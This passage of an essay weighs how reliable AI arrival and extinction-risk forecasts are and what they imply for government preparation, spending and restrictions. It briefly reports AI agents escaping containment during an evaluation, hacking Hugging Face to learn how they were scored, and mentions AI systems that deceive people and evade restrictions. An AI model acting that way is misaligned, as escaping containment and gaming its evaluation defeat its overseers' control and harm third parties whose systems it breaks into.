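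*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* suggests that such large differences arise partly because people have no clear lower limit for the probability of extinction. People who guess the population of Tanzania may be badly wrong, but they know it has more than ten thousand people and fewer than the largest countries. For extinction, one in a thousand and one in a billion can both sound like "very unlikely". Without a lower limit, a change of wording moved college graduates' median estimate for AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

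### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show which forecasters to believe. They argue that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting the end of humanity, and that even a very long record wouldn't expose someone who habitually overestimates rare events.

They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. F is clearly better, but it takes an enormous number of questions before F is 95% likely to have the better score.

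Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below ε, and on those events G's expected Brier score is worse by an amount on the order of ε². Averaged over all events, the gap is on the order of ε³, or about one in a million. Chance in which events happen gives each question's score a variance of about 0.1, so the average score over N questions is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). For this uncertainty to be smaller than the gap, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, the gap is on the order of ε² and the required N is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million.

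The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both equally except on those where G said 1% and F said less. F would then be about 95% likely to win after roughly 100,000 questions, or after 1,000 if all of them were about events with a true chance below 1%. About five of those 1,000 events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply ten. So overestimating rare events can be detected in principle, though Narayanan and Kapoor call it undetectable. They are right about extinction, however, because nobody has such a record for it, and success in forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

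The thought experiment is a weak objection to a 50% forecast. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance to events that really have a 30% chance, and another gives 30%, the second is 95% likely to score better over about 60 shared questions. Forecasters can answer that many questions about AI in a year or two, but they can't practise on HLMI itself, because it will arrive at most once.

### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

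Combining many people's forecasts cancels out their errors only if they don't all make the same error. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI forecasts do share an error. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, and this worry may have drawn some forecasters to forecasting.

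They also think the scoring rules reward high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a person who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone who can't decide whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure.

Selection would presumably make forecasts of arrival dates too early, which can be checked against milestones that have already passed. So far, forecasts that missed have mostly been too late. The selection effect may be real but smaller than whatever made people too cautious. It could also appear only in questions about replacing human workers, where bold forecasts have done worst.

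Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who does use the tournament's numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters usually do better than specialists. But on the tournament's AI questions that have since been settled, the superforecasters did worse than the experts. This removes much of the reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, though it is no reason to believe the 3%.

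### What a government owes the people it restricts

Even a well-informed guess may be a poor basis for coercion. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who bans open models because of a forecast can justify the ban only as well as the forecaster justified the forecast, and "experts say 3%" provides little justification.

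If this principle applied to every burden, governments could do very little. They restrict travel during epidemics on the basis of models that reasonable people dispute, although epidemiologists can at least test their models on earlier epidemics. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the two made the principle a matter of degree. They say a measure needs a stronger justification the more it has these features:

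- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that hasn't yet happened.
- It falls on people who wouldn't themselves cause the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through emergency powers.

An emergency order banning the training of large models would have all three, while a law requiring companies to report serious accidents would have at most a weak form of the first.

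METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up would be hard to defend in public as grounds for a restriction. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which came out shortly before its shares were due to start trading. Anthropic redacted the best evidence, supposedly to keep it from competitors, so even if the estimate is correct, a minister who relied on it couldn't show voters the reasons for it.

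Several readers of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI is "likely to increase" it, as the essay asserts. One reader agreed that policies should be worth having even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also be worth having if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer, in a footnote to the essay, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable rule about coercion, but it only determines who must argue and doesn't reduce the risk. People harmed by an AI disaster would have borne a burden that nobody justified to them. The rule also hardly applies to measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for research or measuring what AI systems can do.

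### What carries over to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to governments using forecasts of AI milestones, because such milestones keep occurring, which lets forecasters prove their skill. They add that when a government is only preparing for economic disruption, it matters less whether every reasonable person would accept the forecast. They therefore accept much of the case for preparation, provided the forecasts are about the right thing.

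Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such forecasts should guide policy. In 2024, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if they accepted the forecast at face value, they would want a safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They agreed with the 96% as the question defined parity, but thought it meant little because exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers. They seem to have been right about exams. AI has since solved hard research problems without any large effect on employment.

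The surveys' definition of HLMI isn't weakened in this way. But the more a definition covers, the harder it is to tell when a system has met it. Nobody has a test for "every task", whereas an exam is quick to mark.

The reference-class problem also affects estimates of arrival dates, but less severely. Davidson thought his comparison with past projects could be off by a factor of three. An error of that size would raise his formula's chance of AGI in the 35 years after 2026 from 9% to 17%, or lower it to 3.5%. This fivefold range is wide, but much narrower than the hundredfold range for extinction.

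Forecasters also agree more about dates than about extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters expected to wait a median of 38 years for "advanced AI", only about 1.6 times the experts' median of 24. The 2023 survey of researchers showed that individuals still disagreed a great deal about dates.

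Half of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys were given the 50% figure and asked for the year by which human-level AI would be that likely. The 50% in their forecasts therefore can't mean that they had no idea, as a sceptic might suspect because people sometimes use "fifty-fifty" that way.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that asking many researchers for a number and publishing the aggregate is "misinformative and should be ignored by policymakers", and they want forecasters to show their process and evidence. This objection counts heavily against the surveys, because most respondents gave no detailed reasons for their dates. Models are better in this respect. Critics have disputed Cotra's assumptions about the brain one at a time, for example, and she has said which of them she changed. Even if its assumptions are shaky, an official could publish such a model for the public to debate.

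Extrapolating a trend falls between relying on past cases and relying on theory, and it becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives an extreme example. Researchers found that the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks followed a regular pattern. If that pattern continued up to the whole human race, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. By comparison, METR's time horizons have grown by more than four orders of magnitude since 2019, and a horizon of one working year is less than two orders of magnitude beyond the latest figure. The step from long software tasks to every human job is weaker.

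### What distrust should do to a forecast

People who distrust a forecast often treat it as a forecast of "later" or "never". Suppose someone starts with Karnofsky's 2021 figures, taken as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2060, but gives them only half the weight after reading Narayanan and Kapoor. The other half must go to some other forecast.

The other half of the weight could go to a vaguer forecast with the same median, say 30% by 2036 and 50% by 2060. The combined chance by 2060 then stays at 50%, but the chance by 2036 doubles to 20%. If it goes instead to Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036 and 13% by 2060, the combined chance by 2060 falls to about 32%, while the chance by 2036 is still 9%. So distrust may move the median date much later or leave it unchanged, depending on what else the person believes. The chance of an early arrival doesn't become negligible in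 either case. It would be negligible only for someone confident that AI will arrive late, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer no method that would justify such confidence either.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have experts state their worries in words than turn "vague intuitions and fears" into numbers that officials then turn back into intuitions and fears. They have a point about how officials use numbers. Lina Khan, for example, called herself an optimist when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of roughly 1 in 7,000, so they also judge optimism by a numerical standard.

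Words such as "negligible" and "likely" also stand for probabilities, but other people can't easily tell which ones. If one official thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 20, both may call it "unlikely" and never discover why they want different policies. If they gave numbers, they would see that they disagree about the risk and could look for the reason. This is a reason to state numbers openly, though doing so doesn't make them more trustworthy.

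Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that policymakers need to estimate what a policy would change, whereas a probability of extinction already includes whatever people will do to prevent it. If everyone were sure of deflecting any asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. The surveys' dates for HLMI are easier to use in this respect because they assume that science continues undisturbed, so they come closer to describing what happens if governments leave AI alone.

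### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor turned from criticizing probabilities to offering their own account of the future, in which AI is a "normal technology" that takes decades to change society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis as a long causal chain. Developers improve a model, companies build products with it, users learn to work with those products, and finally organizations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model removes few of them. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology for reasons other than a lack of inventions.

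Some researchers think people overestimate how fast AI is spreading because they count who has access to it instead of looking at how it is used. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

If the thesis is correct, the survey date matters much less than it seems to, because society would have decades to adapt after HLMI arrives. Revenue has grown faster than the thesis implies, but there is still no large effect on GDP or employment.

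Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past event resembles extinction by AI, but their own thesis also depends on a reference class, because it treats AI like electricity and other general-purpose technologies. They can answer that the spread of technologies has many precedents and extinction has none. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. It concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Unlike electricity, AI might help with its own adoption by designing the products, training the users and redrafting the procedures.

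It's also unclear how confident Narayanan and Kapoor are. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called their scenario "the median outcome" and said they hadn't tried to put probabilities on it. A median leaves up to half of the probability for faster change, and policymakers need to know how much of that half is for much faster change. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide suggests that a good deal of it may be. They write there that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong", and that they are more likely to be wrong at all if AI starts to improve itself.

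Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic side of the argument but not the rest. In an exchange that began with his article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities its makers don't know about, which could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in their reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Their case against restrictions meant to prevent misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society can strengthen its defences. They also argue that nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, while the methods for building AI are widely known.

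### After the events of 2026

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. OpenAI was still testing these agents, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed".

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and so how quickly it could improve in areas like cybersecurity.

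The first of these admissions makes the survey date more relevant. Respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, and under the normal-technology thesis, the consequences come long after that. But harms that can start inside a laboratory may follow with hardly any delay.

They think the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm. The agents hid their tracks badly, the damage was small, and the public reaction was fierce. This is encouraging, but it is evidence only about incidents that came to light, and nobody would have counted any agents that hid their actions well.

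Their policy advice has also changed. They now say they can't be certain that AI will make large-scale cyberattacks easy, but that there is enough evidence it might do so soon to warrant "urgent action". They gave no probability, but they are recommending action against a harm that may not happen, based on what AI systems can already do. They still disagree with people like Karnofsky, largely about how specific the danger has to be and how much a government may demand of people before the harm occurs.

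By November, the two were calling AI "transformative" themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study both AI's potential and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They had barely discussed that possibility in 2025 because they thought the outside bottlenecks would remain. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, which suggests that AI can't yet automate AI research.

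*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from another test. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to find a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up work at Anthropic, because an assistant can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a project alone. But it counts against forecasts that AI will take over all AI research within months.

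### Acting without a consensus of experts

Many people who find the case for preparation plausible still want to wait until experts agree. Karnofsky addressed this reaction in 2021, acknowledging that no field of experts on the arrival of transformative AI existed. Forecasting its arrival draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and he thought AI researchers alone should not do it, just as nobody would leave forecasts of carbon emissions to solar or oil companies.

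He sympathised somewhat with a sceptic who finds the claims too wild, suspects self-delusion and notices that the group making them is small and insular. But he gave three reasons for disagreeing with the sceptic's conclusion, "call me back when there's a mature field".

The first was that there may not be time. Karnofsky argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting them. This partly assumes what the sceptic doubts, because waiting is dangerous only if AI may arrive soon. Someone confident that it would arrive after 2060 could have waited ten years with little risk. But few people had good grounds for that confidence, and events since 2021 have supported Karnofsky's argument. METR, Epoch AI and a standing panel of experts now regularly measure and forecast AI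 progress, so something like a field has formed. Its members still give dates from the late 2020s to the late 2050s and beyond, so a government that decided to wait for them to agree would not yet have acted.

Karnofsky's second reason was that the more seriously people take the hypothesis, the more likely a capable critic is to find any flaw in it. His organisation had commissioned technical reports and outside reviews, which left him more convinced. Reviews commissioned by the organisation itself are a fairly weak test, but the wider invitation to critics also attracted serious opponents, including Narayanan and Kapoor. The chance of finding flaws is a good reason to publish arguments and pay people to attack them, but a poor reason for a government to act on them, because a mistaken law does far more harm than a mistaken report.

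Karnofsky's third argument was that if we ignore anything without a robust consensus, we are guaranteed to miss the cases where acting early matters most. He would accept some risk of deluding himself to avoid that. But false alarms also lack a consensus. If twenty alarms look equally credible and one is real, spending $10 million to investigate each costs $200 million, which is cheap if it averts a catastrophe. Halting twenty technologies to be safe from one would be a very bad policy, because the other nineteen alarms are false. Karnofsky said that the lack of consensus was a reason to "dig hard" before accepting the hypothesis, so his argument supports investigation much more strongly than it supports restrictions.

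People who want to wait for better evidence also need to decide what would count. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named certain signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. He says these things have now happened, and objects to people who respond by choosing a new sign.

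Sceptics may have good reasons to change their test for progress towards human-level AI, as they did when chess turned out to require much less general intelligence than people had thought. The people who proposed the earlier tests also had no better record of forecasting AI than anyone else, so passing those tests doesn't establish when human-level AI will arrive. But if sceptics change the test after every result, no result can ever count against their view. A government that prefers to wait could avoid this by announcing in advance which results would change its policy, and what it would then do.

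## From a probability to a reason to act now

A government risks little by waiting for better evidence if it can still finish preparing before human-level AI arrives. That depends on the arrival date and on the lead time, which is the number of years a preparation takes. If human-level AI arrives in 2057, a government has plenty of time to wait before starting a preparation that takes two years, but almost none if the preparation takes thirty.

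### What a delay costs

Let F(t) be the chance that human-level AI arrives within t years, L the lead time and d the length of a delay. If people start preparing now, AI arrives before they are ready with probability F(L). If they wait d years before starting, that probability rises to F(L + d). Starting now is worthwhile if

[F(L + d) − F(L)] × B > C

B is the loss people avoid by being ready in time, and C is the extra cost of starting now instead of after the delay.

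The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Suppose the chance rises evenly between those dates, and a government needs 15 years to train specialists, pass laws and build an agency. If it starts in 2026, there is about a 24% chance that AI arrives before it is ready in 2041. If it starts in 2036, there is about a 41% chance that AI arrives before it is ready in 2051. The ten-year delay raises the chance of being unprepared by nearly 18 percentage points, so starting now is worthwhile if being ready in time would avoid a loss more than about 6 times the extra cost of starting early.

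If the true probabilities are only a fifth of the panel's, the chance that AI arrives first is 4.7% with the early start and 8.3% with the late one. Starting early is then worthwhile only if the loss avoided is at least about 28 times the extra cost. A sceptic who accepts these lower probabilities could still want to start now if the preparation is cheap enough or the loss large enough.

Uncertainty about when AI will arrive makes it dangerous to delay preparation. The panel's overall median is about 2057, so starting a 15-year preparation in 2042 leaves about a 50% chance that AI arrives before the preparation is finished. A planner who treated the median as the actual arrival date would miss this risk, because waiting until 2042 would be safe if everyone knew that AI would arrive in 2057.

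The rule treats a preparation as useless until it is finished. This is usually too harsh, since a half-staffed agency is better than none. Suppose instead that the preparation's usefulness grows evenly over the 15 years, and that the panel's 20% probability of AI arriving before 2039 is also spread evenly over the years until then. The ten-year delay then loses about 17% of B on average, almost the same as before. Nearly two thirds of that loss now comes from the chance that AI arrives before 2041, when even a preparation started without the delay would be only partly complete.

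One might expect earlier forecasts to strengthen the case for every preparation, but they weaken it for slow ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord breaks down a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo made of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that this happens before January 2029, 63% before January 2033 and 76% before January 2037, with a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. This is what a three-year delay adds to the chance of being too late on each forecast, and how many times the extra cost the loss avoided must be:

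| Forecast | Preparation that takes 3 years | Preparation that takes 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 5 points (22 times) | 5 points (18 times) |
| Kokotajlo | 26 points (4 times) | 3 points (33 times) |

The panel's probabilities are spread so widely that a delay lowers a project's chance of finishing in time by about the same amount whether the project is long or short. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the project's length matters a great deal. A 15-year project will probably finish too late whether it starts now or in three years, while a three-year project may just finish in time if it starts now.

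Ord puts the lead time for a book at about five years, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to take it up. The field of AI governance took longer. Ord recalls that he didn't know what "AI governance" meant when he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, with a median date of 2038. He used to think there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he overrated this argument, because the book would still have an 80% chance of being in time. Putting it off for five years would raise the chance of being too late from 20% to about 41%.

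### Reasons to wait

People who prepare later know more about what they are preparing for. Ord points out that nine years ago, neither large language models nor the transformer design they run on existed. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he thinks the leading companies, the governments and the core technology may all be different from today's. Someone who spends the years until then preparing for the AI industry of 2026 may find that much of the work no longer applies.

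Economists use the term option value for what a person gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Suppose a government can build either of two kinds of regulator, only one of which will suit human-level AI. Nobody can tell which in 2026, but it will be obvious by 2036. Either kind takes 15 years to build. The panel's figures give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On those figures, a regulator started in 2026 and ready in 2041 has about a 56% chance of being in place when AGI arrives later in the century, compared with 39% for one started in 2036 and ready in 2051.

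If the government guesses now and can't change its mind, it has a 28% chance of having the right regulator in place, because its guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. Waiting until 2036 raises that chance to 39%. Guessing now, with the option to start again in 2036 if it guessed wrong, raises it to 48%, but the government then has to pay for two regulators half of the time.

So waiting is better than making an irreversible choice unless the first guess has at least a 69% chance of being right, while a choice the government can correct is worth making early if corrections are easy. This is a good reason to be careful with early laws. Companies build their businesses around a law and officials defend the powers it gives them, so a mistake from 2026 could still be in force when human-level AI arrives. This concern hardly applies to training people or measuring what AI systems can do, since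 the skills and measurements would be useful to any later regulator.

Waiting also has option value only if the information arrives in time to act on it. Ord thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to go away until the events are so close that only the most hurried responses are possible. Some information won't come from waiting at all, because people have to try methods of controlling AI systems to find out which ones fail.

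Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay the technology rather than the preparation for it. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. By this reasoning, a society that doesn't yet know whether it can control a powerful system keeps more options open by not deploying it. The value of waiting depends on what people lose in the meantime, such as medical treatments that AI would have helped to discover.

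Early alarm can also backfire. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who warned that extremely powerful AI was imminent gave its makers free publicity. He thinks they also helped persuade the US government that it needed the technology for purposes including war, and may have made the public less likely to believe a later warning. He offers little evidence that the warnings had these effects, and companies had plenty of other ways to attract investors. But warnings that name a year do risk making later ones less credible. Ord shares this worry, and advises people not to say things that will discredit them if AI takes a long time. A researcher who works quietly on a technical problem runs much less of this risk than a campaigner.

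A government that doesn't spend the money in 2026 could invest it or improve hospitals, so economists discount future benefits. At a discount rate of r a year, a benefit that arrives in t years counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its full size. In the 15-year example, the delay matters if AI arrives between 2041 and 2051, about 20 years from now. At 3% a year, a loss then counts for 55% of its full size, so the loss avoided must be about 10 times the extra cost, up from 6 times without discounting. At 7%, it must be about 22 times the extra cost.

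Discounting makes less difference than these ratios suggest, because the extra cost of starting early is usually smaller than the whole cost. If the preparation would cost the same in 2036, delaying it saves only the return on ten years' investment, which is 26% of the cost at 3% a year and 49% at 7%. To justify starting now, the loss avoided then has to be only about 2.6 times the total cost of the preparation at the lower rate, or 11 times at the higher one. Starting an agency early costs more than this, because someone has to pay its staff for the additional ten years.

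The choice of discount rate is also open to dispute. It makes sense to discount money because invested money grows and people in the future will probably be richer. It is harder to justify counting a death in 2046 about a quarter as much as a death in 2026, as a 7% rate would.

### Asteroids, aliens and Mars

Many people have argued by analogy that we should act now even if human-level AI is decades away. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Governments would start work at once, he argued, because they couldn't know beforehand how long a solution would take. In a 2014 newspaper article, Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and two colleagues compared AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought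 it would be strange to simply wait for the aliens to arrive.

Both comparisons assume things that critics of the AI argument dispute. The asteroid is certain to arrive, and the aliens have announced themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that because governments have to set priorities, they don't worry much about alien invasions. AI also differs from an asteroid in that it can bring benefits and several large companies are building it.

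A closer analogy might be a blurred object that some astronomers think is a ship, with even odds that it arrives by the late 2050s, perhaps carrying cures for many diseases. Building better telescopes and planning for several kinds of visitor would make sense, but firing missiles at it would be much less obviously right. The analogies therefore support preparation but only weakly support restrictions.

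Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is an argument against acting now. By the lead-time rule, he would be right if human-level AI is at least several hundred years away, because almost none of the probability would then fall between 2041 and 2051, and the ten-year delay would do practically no harm. Overpopulation would also come with plenty of warning, since people would first have to get to Mars and then multiply there for generations. AI could come with much less. Russell replied in his book that the world was behaving more like someone who plans to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

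Ng also doubted that he could do anything productive so early. If the work achieves nothing, B is zero whatever the date. This doubt is less persuasive in 2026, because researchers can test their methods on AI systems that already deceive people and evade restrictions. They still can't be sure that methods that work on these systems will work on much more capable ones.

Climate change is a better precedent for planning over a long horizon. Governments routinely discuss the climate of 2055 or 2100, so they can't consistently refuse to consider human-level AI merely because it may be 30 years away. The comparison is weaker when it comes to how each problem develops. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* objected that future climate change is present climate change "accelerated", whereas nothing guarantees that today's narrow AI will lead to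 superintelligence. That objection is somewhat weaker now that companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones. But climate scientists can calculate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Delaying action on climate also does definite harm, because each year's emissions add to the total, whereas delaying action on AI does harm only if AI arrives before people are ready.

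### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is finite. Most people distrust this kind of argument, since it would let anyone control them by promising or threatening something big enough. Critics often say that arguments about AI risk are a version of Pascal's wager in which the threat is extinction rather than damnation.

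The wager is suspicious because its answer doesn't depend on the probability. An infinite reward is worth any finite sacrifice, whether the odds are 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. In the lead-time rule, by contrast, cutting the probabilities to a fifth raised the required ratio of loss to extra cost from 6 to 28. Someone who thought a ten-year delay added only a one-in-a-million chance of being too late would need the loss to be a million times the extra cost to justify acting now, and could reasonably decline.

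A 50% chance is also far too large for Pascal's problem to arise. People often make the opposite mistake and do nothing because a danger may not materialise. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't.

But the 50% is the chance that human-level AI arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe may be far lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the experts on the same panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Any given preparation would presumably prevent only some of these catastrophes.

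Suppose that the arrival of AI brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, and that being prepared lowers it to 4.5%. The loss avoided, B, is then 0.5% of the loss from a catastrophe. Starting in 2026 instead of 2036 makes people 18 percentage points more likely to be ready, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,100. Governments routinely deal with risks this small in medicine and road safety. A single researcher in a project of a thousand people might lower the chance by about one in a million, but a government deciding whether to fund the project should consider the effect of the whole project, as it does when it funds a fire service.

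Smaller disasters don't raise the problem. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage, and the general public gave 35%.

Pascal's problem does return if someone counts the vast number of people who might live in the future, because preventing extinction then looks worth almost any sacrifice, at almost any probability. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base policy on this argument, since it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices. They also argue that it is unnecessary, because the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments already use implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people alive now.

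### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones carried out such an analysis for AI. US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person, at about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at 5% to 10% of income a year. Since spending may remove only part of the risk, Jones adds a term for how effective it is:

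s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP that society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction, δ is that risk, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of average consumption and is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 for η and 1% for δ as cautious values. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

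This is only a rough calculation, because η and δ both change as spending rises. Jones's full model allows for that. In its baseline version, there is a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones discounts the future at about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also changed one assumption at a time:

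| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

The date makes surprisingly little difference. Moving the danger from 5 years away to 20 lowers the share of GDP spent each year by about two fifths, but the spending lasts four times as long, so the total rises from about 0.85 of a year's GDP to about two years' GDP. Jones assumes that society starts spending at once, so he doesn't test whether it would do better to wait.

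The effectiveness of the spending matters much more, and nobody has measured it. The best amount can fall to zero if either the share of the risk that spending could remove or the effectiveness of the money is a fifth of its baseline value and the other is also somewhat low. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33% of them. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose for his assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%, so the 33% is not the probability that spending would be useless.

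The arrival forecasts enter the calculation through δ. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, gets a risk of 1%, the same as Jones's baseline. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert on the panel gives a 1% chance that a catastrophe caused by AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. If such a catastrophe killed exactly 10%, each person's risk of death would be 0.1%, and the best amount to spend in Jones's model would be zero. If progress is rapid, the experts' 5% chance implies a risk of at least 0.5%, which would justify spending 8.3% of GDP under his ten-year assumption. The match is rough because 2050 is 24 years away, but it shows that two ordinary expert estimates can lead to opposite policies.

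Jones's calculation also compares spending on AI risk only with ordinary consumption. A government that could save a life another way for much less than $10 million should do that first. It is also doubtful that anyone could spend such sums well. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right figure, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is over 6,000 times the highest estimate of world spending on the alignment problem in 2020. A field can't grow by that factor in a few years without running out of capable people, so most of the early money would have to go on training more or on other kinds of protection. Jones's result supports the claim that present spending is too low much better than it supports any particular budget.

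### When even the sceptics' dates are close

The older debate about whether to prepare for advanced AI was largely about when it would arrive. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might be only 10 or 20 years away. They wanted to begin safety research, improve security at AI companies and build international agreement on which systems were too dangerous, all of which could take decades. Their opponents saw no sign that such AI would arrive in the next 30 years and thought the effort would be wasted. Toner considers both positions sensible, given when each side expected advanced AI.

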